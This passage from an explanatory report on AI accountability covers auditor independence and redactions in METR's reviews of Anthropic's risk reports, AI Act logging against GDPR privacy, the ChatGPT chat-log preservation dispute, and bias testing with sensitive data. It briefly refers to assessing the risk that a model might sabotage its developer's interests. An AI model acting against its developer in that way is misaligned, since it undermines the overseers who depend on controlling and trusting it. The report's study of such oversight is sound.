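Outsiders still have to trust the auditor's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

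In May, METR found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it found that a later one understated the acceleration. That METR published these findings is some evidence that it does not merely want to please the company. But readers can't know which criticisms an auditor softened or dropped. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of the project, which included a "silent exit option" for participants. If a company can leave without the public knowing, the published results may come from the companies with the least to hide.

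The auditor has to trust that the company has shown it everything important. METR could ask for data it knew or suspected existed, but Anthropic could refuse, and METR would not have known to ask about a project that nobody had mentioned. Interviews help because it is harder for a company to keep fifteen conversations consistent than one document. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which SB 53 includes, also helps.

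A regulator with legal powers can solve the problem of revocable access. The European AI Office can demand documents and fine a company that withholds them. But a regulator may lack the skill to interpret what it receives. Even METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. METR gives the AI Office technical assistance, which should improve the office's judgement. But a mistaken assumption at METR could then affect two of the tiers.

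A current dispute in Britain is over whether a parliament belongs in one of these tiers. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the complete assessment or a reason for each redaction. In a letter, White gave one general reason for all the redactions and declined to hand over the full text. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He pointed out that a reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

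Byrne's reasoning is sound, since competitors learn nothing from a document that stays in a committee room. Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks, because members of parliament and their staff don't work under METR's security rules. The committee could address that worry by reading the text on Anthropic's premises without taking copies. If Anthropic refused even that, fear of leaks would be a much less convincing explanation for its refusal.

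### Telling a security redaction from a commercial one

An auditor can check a developer's stated reasons for redacting text that readers can't see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined the redactions in a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's interests. METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

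Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the public safety label should also have included operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But it judged that publishing any of the five would not have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk, and the redacted material had little influence on METR's own conclusions.

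In March the labels were mostly accurate and the missing text mattered little, but in November it mattered a great deal. The public was given only one reason for all the redactions, which combined commercial and safety concerns.

Without an auditor, an outsider can still ask who could use the redacted information, how long it will stay secret, and what the company publishes when its results are good. Anyone with an account can use instructions for getting past a safety filter, but only the few organisations that can afford to train a large model can use a training method, so withholding the method suggests a commercial motive or concern about the race between developers. A weakness in a filter stops being dangerous once the company has fixed it, so a company that cites security should be able to publish the details later. If the company advertises a test score one month and calls the same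 kind of score a security risk the next, the second claim is hard to believe.

Auditors could state how each redacted item affected their conclusion. For example, METR might write, "Anthropic redacted the share of experiments that AI agents designed, as a trade secret. This figure raised our estimate." Readers would then know whether the missing evidence raised or lowered the estimate, while a competitor would learn almost nothing useful. This method fails when describing the item would reveal the secret, and METR encountered a few such redactions.

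Redaction rules also don't cover information that a company never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic's February risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to justify redactions but not omissions, so a company that wants to avoid questions can publish a short summary without redactions.

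## Keeping records for accountability while protecting users' privacy

If software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, an investigator may have to find out months later what the applicant entered, which version of the software was running and what result it produced. Without a record, nobody can tell whether the mistake came from the software, an employee or the applicant. This is why the OECD asks for traceability as part of accountability. But anyone who opens that record can also read about the applicant's income, family or health.

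### The logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can recognise risks and monitor how the systems work in use. It gives a fixed list of what to log only for systems that identify people at a distance. These must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. They don't have to log faces that matched nobody. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but an investigator may be able to examine a false match and not a missed one.

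Under the EU AI Act's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. According to *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, providers must also tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and give authorities access to them.

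Some disputes take longer than six months. If a rejected job applicant learns after eight months that the employer's software favoured men, the employer may already have deleted the logs.

### What privacy law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by contrast, restricts the records organisations can keep about people. Under its principle of *data minimisation*, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them. This right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that EU or national law obliges the organisation to keep and data it needs for legal claims.

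An employer could therefore refuse to erase a log while the AI Act requires it to keep one. But that requirement doesn't justify everything in the log. If the employer stores a recording of every job interview when a note of the score would be enough, it will struggle to argue that Article 12 required this. Article 19 doesn't settle how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. It lets data protection law change the six-month minimum for keeping logs, but the GDPR doesn't specify a number of months.

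The GDPR also creates a need for records, because an organisation must be able to show that it complies. To prove that it erased someone's data, a company has to keep a record of the erasure, ideally one that doesn't contain the erased data.

### The draft standard on AI logging

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, could supply some of the detail that Article 12 lacks. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Such a model sets out what information belongs in a log and how it is related, so auditors can more easily compare logs from different suppliers.

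Organisations are supposed to use the standard with a risk management system, so what they should record depends largely on the risks they have found. A hospital worried that nurses will approve bad advice too quickly might log each approval and how long it took. A warehouse might log each emergency stop of a robot. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the draft also addresses privacy, security and performance.

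The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 went out for comment in Europe in November 2025. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it had reached the final draft stage, where national bodies vote on the text but normally can't change its technical content. The European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still open for comment. iTeh Standards gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

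### The order to keep deleted chats

The conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy arose on a much larger scale in a New York copyright case. The court had to weigh similar interests, although the case falls under American law and an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under the AI Act.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers have since joined the litigation. They accuse the companies of copying millions of articles to train AI models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce articles for its users. Users' conversations can show how often it did. But OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, while American copyright law gives copyright owners three years to sue.

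In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation" of the logs. She asked OpenAI whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws. By May it had not told her whether it would save any of this data without an order, and the publishers had argued that the volume of data was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

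According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free version of ChatGPT and the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions. Exempt customers included users of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, and businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose chats OpenAI never stores. OpenAI put the saved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

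The next day, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, saying that the order forced it to disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people and organisations (OpenAI, 2025). She refused. In June, OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and argued that no evidence justified such a sweeping order (OpenAI, 2025).

Several users, including Aidan Hunt, also asked Wang to withdraw the order, according to TechRadar's *New judge's ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record*. Gizmodo's *Judge Says Requiring ChatGPT to Save Chat Logs* reports that the objectors called it a "nationwide mass surveillance program", a description Wang rejected. The users had a stronger complaint than OpenAI in one respect, because they had no part in the lawsuit and had deleted their chats on the company's promise that the chats would disappear.

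Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

If users are more likely to delete chats that reproduce articles, the surviving chats are a biased sample. In a hypothetical set of one million chats, 100 reproduce an article. If users delete half of those and a tenth of the rest, about 900,000 chats survive, and 50 of them contain an article. An investigator would find about 56 per million instead of 100. But people also delete chats about illnesses, affairs and debts, and once the chats are gone, nobody can test whether those reproducing articles were deleted more often.

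The duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI had to keep storing what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about ninety listed web domains, many of which look like small news sites. Using such a list preserves evidence much more narrowly, because it covers accounts the publishers have a reason to examine and lets most other users delete their chats.

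### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and in May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion. The parties eventually agreed on 20 million, which OpenAI began to de-identify by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers. In October they disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers could see.

The publishers wanted the whole sample, but OpenAI offered to search it for text from their articles and hand over the matches. For the remaining chats, it proposed *classifiers*, programs that sort chats by topic or purpose, so that the publishers could learn how people use ChatGPT without reading what they wrote. The publishers objected that this would expose their lawyers' confidential work, presumably because search terms reveal what a lawyer is looking for.

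Wang's *Order* of 7 November sided with the publishers. It found that OpenAI had failed to explain why de-identification and the existing protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it, did not protect users enough. In December she added that even chats containing no articles were relevant, because OpenAI's defence of *fair use*, an American rule that allows some copying without permission, relies partly on the other things people do with ChatGPT. She also counted the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million as a safeguard, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

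OpenAI (2025) replied in its objection of 10 December that removing a name does not make a chat about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. Removing a name can also fail to hide who the person is. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because the court had let the Times withhold its own staff's AI chats. By the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or between 200 and 1,200, had a specific connection to their works.

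OpenAI also relied on a 2010 appeal ruling about wiretaps. A judge had ordered defendants to hand over thousands of recorded phone calls, and the appeal court found that the order should have covered only the relevant ones. The publishers answered that their lawyers and experts had worked under the protective order for two years and given OpenAI "zero cause for concern". OpenAI replied that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

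Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He reasoned that the court had no duty to choose the least burdensome method, and that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. The second point is rather weak, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has chosen to tell OpenAI, but hardly a newspaper's lawyers. The publishers had good reason to want more than OpenAI's matches, since a search for identical text misses paraphrases and OpenAI, their opponent, would have run it. But that supports an independent search at least as well as it supports handing over every chat.

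OpenAI complied. It says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that access controls stop the publishers from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for obstructing the search for evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

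OpenAI now uses the chats it fought to withhold in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief of 23 October in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, and that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. If the sample is representative, ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 reproductions. The publishers' own request for a ruling without a trial covers only training, where they count 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled as of 2 November 2026.

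### What each privacy measure costs an investigator

Engineers can reduce the conflict by recording less, or by making records harder to open. Each method leaves some later question unanswered. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to decide claims for a heating allowance, and its log contains this invented entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 10:42 |
| Claimant | Marta Lind, account 58213 |
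| Software | Version 4.1 |
| Message | "I left my job in January because of depression. Do I still qualify?" |
| Answer | "No. You must have worked for the past three months." |
| Result | Claim closed under rule 12 |

Rule 12 makes an exception for people who stopped work because of illness, so the answer is wrong.

The office could log only the time, the version and the result, leaving out the answer and Marta's message, which includes health data. An investigator could then count how often version 4.1 closed claims under rule 12, but could not find out whether Marta had mentioned her illness, so her case would look like a correct refusal. A field for "illness mentioned" would help, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand, and it would put health data back into the log. OpenAI's classifiers have a similar limit, because they sort chats only into categories that somebody has already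 chosen.

A *hash* partly makes up for missing content. It is a short code that a program computes from a text, and changing even one letter produces a different code. If Marta has saved her chat, the investigator can check her copy against the hash. If she hasn't, the hash is no use, because nobody can turn it back into the text. (The office should mix a secret value into the calculation, or someone could guess short messages and test each guess.)

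If the office used pseudonyms, it would replace Marta's name and account number with a code such as U-7731. If it destroys the list that links codes to names, the investigator can see the wrong answer but can't find out who should get the allowance. If every chat gets a new code, the investigator also can't tell whether forty wrong refusals affected forty people or one person who kept trying. A neighbour who knows when and why Marta left her job might still recognise her, much as the reporters recognised the AOL user. If the office keeps the list, it can identify her, but the GDPR still treats the log as personal data.

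Encryption with separate keys preserves the whole entry. The office could store the encrypted log while an ombudsman holds the keys, so that neither could read it alone. If each claimant had a different key, the ombudsman could also carry out an erasure request by destroying that claimant's key, even if copies of the entry remained in old backups. The investigator could open Marta's entry with her key, but would have to open everyone's to find out who else had received the same wrong answer. OpenAI's archive is also hard to search, because it compresses old chats and leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. Finding every mention of a newspaper would mean unpacking billions of chats.

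The office could also delete entries after six months unless a dispute arises, in which case a *legal hold* suspends deletion. Marta's entry is still there if she complains in May, but it is gone if she first hears of the exception for illness in October. The investigator then can't find out what the assistant told her, or whether version 4.1 made more mistakes than the version before it. The hold needs limits too. For Marta's complaint, the office could save all refusals under rule 12 and keep deleting everything else, whereas Wang's order of May 2025 covered nearly every consumer who used ChatGPT.

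Under the last method, a neutral expert searches the full log and reports only the results. In the ChatGPT case, the publishers could have given the expert their search terms without showing them to OpenAI, and their lawyers would not have needed access to strangers' chats. At the benefits office, the expert might report forty wrong refusals under rule 12. But the investigator won't learn whether the assistant also discouraged ill people from applying if nobody asked the expert to check. The investigator also has to trust the expert's reading of the chats, just as the public has to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

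The office can combine several of these methods, for example by keeping encrypted messages for six months and a pseudonymous event log for three years. Marta's message would have been deleted by the time she complained in October, but the log could still show an unusual number of refusals under rule 12. If the office had kept the list linking codes to names, it could then write to everyone refused under that rule and ask whether they had been ill.

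## Testing for discrimination with sensitive personal data

A fairness test compares groups, so the tester has to know who belongs to which group. If a benefits office leaves ethnicity out of its logs, nobody can check whether its software refuses one ethnic group more often than another, though an investigator looking into a single claim will rarely need that information. European privacy law restricts much of the data on group membership more tightly than other personal data.

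The OECD principles put non-discrimination, fairness and privacy in a single principle, on human rights, without ranking them. An organisation that collects its applicants' ethnicity to test for bias can therefore cite the same principle as an applicant who refuses to disclose theirs.

### Why hiding ethnicity from the software is not enough

Suppose an employer uses software to choose which applicants to interview, and never gives it their ethnicity. The software still has their postcodes, schools and languages. If most members of a minority live in two districts, and the employer rarely hired anyone from there in the past, software trained on those decisions can learn to give applicants with those postcodes lower scores. The postcode is then a *proxy*, a characteristic that stands in for membership of a group.

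The employer would need group labels to detect this, because its ordinary figures cover all applicants together. If half the applicants belong to the minority, an overall invitation rate of 27.5% could mean that the software invites 27.5% of each group, or 30% of the majority and 25% of the minority.

A gap of five points gives the employer a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the two groups may differ in experience or qualifications. It would also pass a common American rule of thumb, under which regulators become suspicious when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's (25% is 83% of 30%). Developers also need group labels to correct a bias, for instance to check whether removing the postcode narrows the gap.

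Keeping a file of applicants' religion or sexual orientation creates a risk that a manager will misuse it or a thief will publish it. The people in the file bear that risk, while most of the benefit of testing goes to those who apply after the employer has fixed the software.

### The EU's ban and its exception

The GDPR generally bans processing special-category data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of the current rule, lists data on people's race or ethnicity, health, genes, sex life, sexual orientation, trade union membership, and political, religious or philosophical views. The ban also covers biometric data, such as facial images, when an organisation uses it to identify someone. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so an employer can usually test for a gap between men and women under the ordinary privacy rules. Testing for ethnic discrimination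 is much harder because the ban covers data on ethnicity.

The GDPR has exceptions, including one for explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because applicants may fear that they will be rejected if they refuse. And if those who expect discrimination refuse most often, the test will miss many of the people it is meant to protect.

Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act added an exception designed for bias testing. It allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

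- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people, under a duty of confidentiality, have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
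- The provider's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions make the result harder to check. After the provider deletes the labels, an investigator can read why the provider thought it needed them, but can't repeat the test. The provider also can't easily tell whether the bias has returned after an update unless it collects new labels. The ban on access by others makes it difficult to share the labels with an independent auditor.

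### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) in July 2026 and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. It kept the six conditions but let many more organisations use the exception.

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
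| Who may use the exception | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Test for providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Test for everyone else | No exception | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary, and only for biases likely to cause certain serious effects |

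Providers of high-risk systems may now process the data only "to the extent strictly necessary to ensure bias detection and correction". Everyone else must meet the same test. In addition, the possible bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article particularly emphasises feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For example, hiring software that learns from the careers of the people it selected has no data on how the people it rejected would have done.

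The stricter wording followed objections from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted in January, they supported a wider exception in principle. They accepted that some systems outside the high-risk list can do serious harm, and that failing to detect a bias may endanger more people than testing for it does. But they asked the legislators to restore strict necessity for everyone and, for systems that are not high-risk, to limit the exception to cases where the possible harm from bias was "sufficiently serious" to justify using such data.

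They also complained that the Commission had given no examples of lower-risk systems that would need the exception, and that its wording did not make clear whether organisations were required to test or only allowed to.

The legislators restored the strict test and supplied an example, software that scores applications for public permits or licences. They did not adopt the words "sufficiently serious". The list of effects partly serves the same purpose, though almost any bias against an ethnic group could plausibly have "a negative impact on fundamental rights". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued in June that the amendment "weakens or complicates" the safeguards for special-category data. This seems too harsh about the conditions, which are the same as before. But far more organisations may now collect the data, which creates more files that can leak.

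Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias from December 2027 at the earliest, and the legislators wanted them to be able to use the exception before then to prepare. Everyone else may use the exception but has no duty to test. Employers who test bought-in software may therefore create evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court, and they would have nothing to disclose if they never tested. The exception removes a legal obstacle for employers who want to test, but it does not give other employers a reason to do so.

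The GDPR still applies to any such test. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from Article 4a and one other article. According to the EDPB and EDPS, data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising these tests. An employer could therefore satisfy an AI regulator that its test was thorough and still have to convince a data protection authority that it didn't collect too much personal data.

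### What the standards on bias require

ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), is a technical specification from subcommittee SC 42. It covers software that sorts cases into categories or predicts a number, and sets out steps for every stage of a system's life, from buying data to retiring the system.

Organisations have to decide before the evaluation how much error they will tolerate, justify that choice and make the criteria testable. If the system is less accurate for some groups than for others, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. Setting the criteria in advance is valuable because a developer who sees the results first can usually find some measure on which the system looks fair.

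TS 12791 also tells organisations to consider at-risk groups in their data even when nobody has labelled the members, which ISO/IEC says can uncover proxy bias. For example, an employer could probably use public statistics to check whether postcodes track ethnicity in its city. But to measure how the software treats the group, the employer would need labels or some substitute for them. The specification separately lists the protection of personal information among the aspects of a data source to evaluate where appropriate. A company could record both a privacy problem and a fairness problem with the same dataset and have no rule for deciding which takes priority.

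CEN and CENELEC adopted TS 12791 in 2024, but *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of the European standards bodies, stresses that it is a technical specification, not a full standard. It gives no presumption of conformity. EN 18283, which the Commission requested to support the AI Act's rules on data, is meant to provide that. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, JTC 21 circulated a working draft in March 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation used the five-week consultation to propose more guidance on reducing bias.

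DIN's standard *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) is still a draft. Its project page lists an English version, prEN 18283:2026, dated November 2026. DIN had already given that date in May, so it may be a planned date and doesn't show that public comment has begun.

The draft covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. Its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification of the system. Tying this to the AI Act should stop companies from declaring that they don't mind a bias. Even so, the scope mentions the wishes of the companies that make and use the system, but not those of the people it assesses.

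### How much sensitive data a test needs

Suppose the employer asks 400 past applicants from each group for permission to use their data, runs their applications through the software, and finds selection rates of 30% and 25%. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician calculates its *standard error*, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples of the same size. With *n* people in each group:

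standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70/*n* + 0.25 × 0.75/*n*)

With 400 people per group, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. Statisticians usually take a range of about two standard errors on either side of the result, and here that range includes zero.

| People per group | Standard error of the gap | 95% range for the true gap | Can the employer rule out chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.2 points | −1.2 to 11.2 points | No |
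| 1,250 | 1.8 points | 1.5 to 8.5 points | Yes |
| 4,000 | 1.0 point | 3.0 to 7.0 points | Yes |

With 400 people per group, software that treated both groups alike would still show a gap this large in about one test in nine. The result doesn't show that the software is fair either, since the true gap could be eleven points. With 4,000 people per group, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap, but the employer would have to collect ten times as much sensitive data. The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

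The same arithmetic gives "strictly necessary" a more exact meaning. If the true gap is five points, a test with about 1,250 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting it, a common target in research. An employer that collected 4,000 labels per group would have to justify the other 2,750. It might be able to, because detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. Someone therefore has to decide how small a gap matters before anyone can say how much data is necessary, and Article 4a gives no figure.

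Discrimination against small minorities is the hardest to test for. The employer needs data on about 600 members of a small group to have the same chance of detecting a five-point gap, even when it compares them with a very large majority. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, the employer would have to ask some 30,000 applicants about their ethnicity to find those 600. Few employers have that many applicants. A supplier that sells the software to hundreds of employers could combine their applicants' data, but that would create a much larger file of sensitive data.

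### Testing with fewer sensitive records

The first condition of Article 4a requires an organisation to show that other data would not work. The four most common substitutes each work for some questions but not others.

The employer could guess people's groups from their names or addresses. Suppose the guesses are right 80% of the time and the two groups are equally large. A fifth of those the employer labels as majority are then minority, so their measured selection rate is 29% instead of 30%. The rate for those labeled as minority rises from 25% to 26%. The five-point gap shrinks to three, and detecting it takes about 3,500 people per group instead of 1,250.

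An employer that knows the error rate can correct for it only if the wrong guesses are unrelated to selection, and often they are related. For example, both the guessing program and the hiring software may treat a woman who takes her husband's surname as a member of the majority. Guessing may also fall under the ban, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a protected characteristic can itself be special-category data. It also gives the people concerned no chance to refuse.

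An organisation can test an algorithm for discrimination without collecting new sensitive data if a trusted third party already holds the data it needs. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to choose which students to check for misuse of the higher grant for living away from home. It scored students on their type of course, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on migration background, supplied totals by group. These showed that the algorithm gave high risk scores more often to students with a non-European migration background. The Dutch government apologised in 2024.

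Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch public sector risk profiling algorithm using an unsupervised bias detection tool*, then tried to find the same disparity without the labels. Their tool sorted more than 250,000 students into clusters by other characteristics, looked for clusters with unusual scores, and found the known disparity. But their simulations showed ways such a tool can mislead, so they recommend it as a starting point for human experts. Their result is also easier to interpret because they could compare it with the official totals, which most employers don't have.

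Article 4a may make the third-party method harder for companies, because data collected under the article must not reach other parties. An employer could send a statistics office its applicants' names and results and receive only totals, so the employer would never hold the sensitive data. The office would need its own legal basis for linking the records. This method works much better in the Netherlands, which has detailed population registers, than in France, where the state generally doesn't record ethnicity.

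Testers can avoid using real people's data by using synthetic data. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave five language models about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored female candidates higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similarly qualified candidates. The researchers estimated that these biases could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. An employer would need tens of thousands of sensitive records to detect such small gaps among real applicants, whereas the number of invented CVs is limited only by the cost of running the models.

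Invented CVs can show how changing only the name affects hiring software's output, but not whether the software disadvantages a minority through postcodes or career breaks, because that depends on how real applicants differ. A developer could generate more realistic applicants from real records, but somebody would then have to collect sensitive data to build the generator. If the developer guesses the differences instead, the test results partly depend on those guesses.

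*Differential privacy* limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. A program adds random noise so that including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Suppose the employer publishes four totals, the numbers of selected and rejected applicants in each group. With ε = 1, the noise in each total is typically about 1.4 people, and the standard error for 400 people per group stays close to 3.2 points. With ε = 0.1, the noise is about 14 people and the standard error rises to 5.0 points. For 4,000 people per group, ε = 0.1 raises the standard error only from 1.0 to 1.1 points.

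Strong privacy therefore distorts the results less for large groups than for small ones, which fits the finding by Sanderson and colleagues that noise harms under-represented groups more. But this method protects only the published totals, and the employer, or somebody working for it, still holds the raw labels.

An older survey technique adds the noise earlier. Each applicant's device could report the true group with 80% probability and the other group otherwise, so the employer would never know for certain which group anyone belonged to. If the groups are equally large, the employer again needs about 3,500 people per group, as with the guessed labels. But it now knows the exact error rate, and the errors are unrelated to selection, so it can correct the result. It collects nearly three times as many labels as it would without the noise, but each label reveals less.

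An employer that suspects its hiring software reacts to names should start by testing it with invented CVs, because these don't intrude on anyone's privacy. If it suspects the software relies on a proxy for a sensitive trait, it will probably need real data on that trait. The least intrusive source is totals from an institution that already holds the data.

### When two measures of fairness conflict

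Even with perfect labels, an employer has to choose a measure of fairness. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed that some of these measures can't all hold at once. She studied software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants in Florida who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a high-risk rating almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

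Both claims can be true because of an identity that holds for any such prediction. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that really has the predicted outcome. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction is right. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the software misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without it whom the software wrongly flags. Then:

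FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the software flags no one wrongly or misses everyone it should flag.

Suppose hiring software rejects applicants it expects to quit within a year. In group A, 200 of every 1,000 applicants would quit in that time, and in group B, 100 would. In both groups, the software rejects 60% of the applicants who would quit, and half of all the applicants it rejects would have stayed.

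| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would quit within a year | 200 | 100 |
| Rejected, and would have quit | 120 | 60 |
| Rejected, but would have stayed | 120 | 60 |
| Share of those who would have stayed whom the software rejects | 15% (120 of 800) | 6.7% (60 of 900) |

A rejection is equally reliable in both groups, but a loyal applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. The employer could equalise the false positive rates by using a stricter threshold for rejection in group A, but then it would identify fewer of the people in that group who would quit, or its rejections would no longer be equally reliable in the two groups. It would also need to know every applicant's group when it decides, which goes well beyond testing a sample, and treating applicants differently by ethnicity may itself be illegal.

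The measures also require different data. To compare selection rates, the employer needs only people's groups and the software's decisions. To compare false positive rates, it must also know who would have stayed, and it can't observe this for people it never hired. It could find out by hiring some applicants at random, regardless of the software's advice, and keeping their ethnicity on file for a year while it waits to see who leaves.

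## Explaining a credit score and obtaining redress

A fairness test can show that software treats a group badly, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was rejected or change the decision. For that, she needs an explanation, and then someone who must act on her objection. European courts have worked out what the explanation must contain, mostly in disputes over credit scores. There is much less law on what must happen after she receives it.

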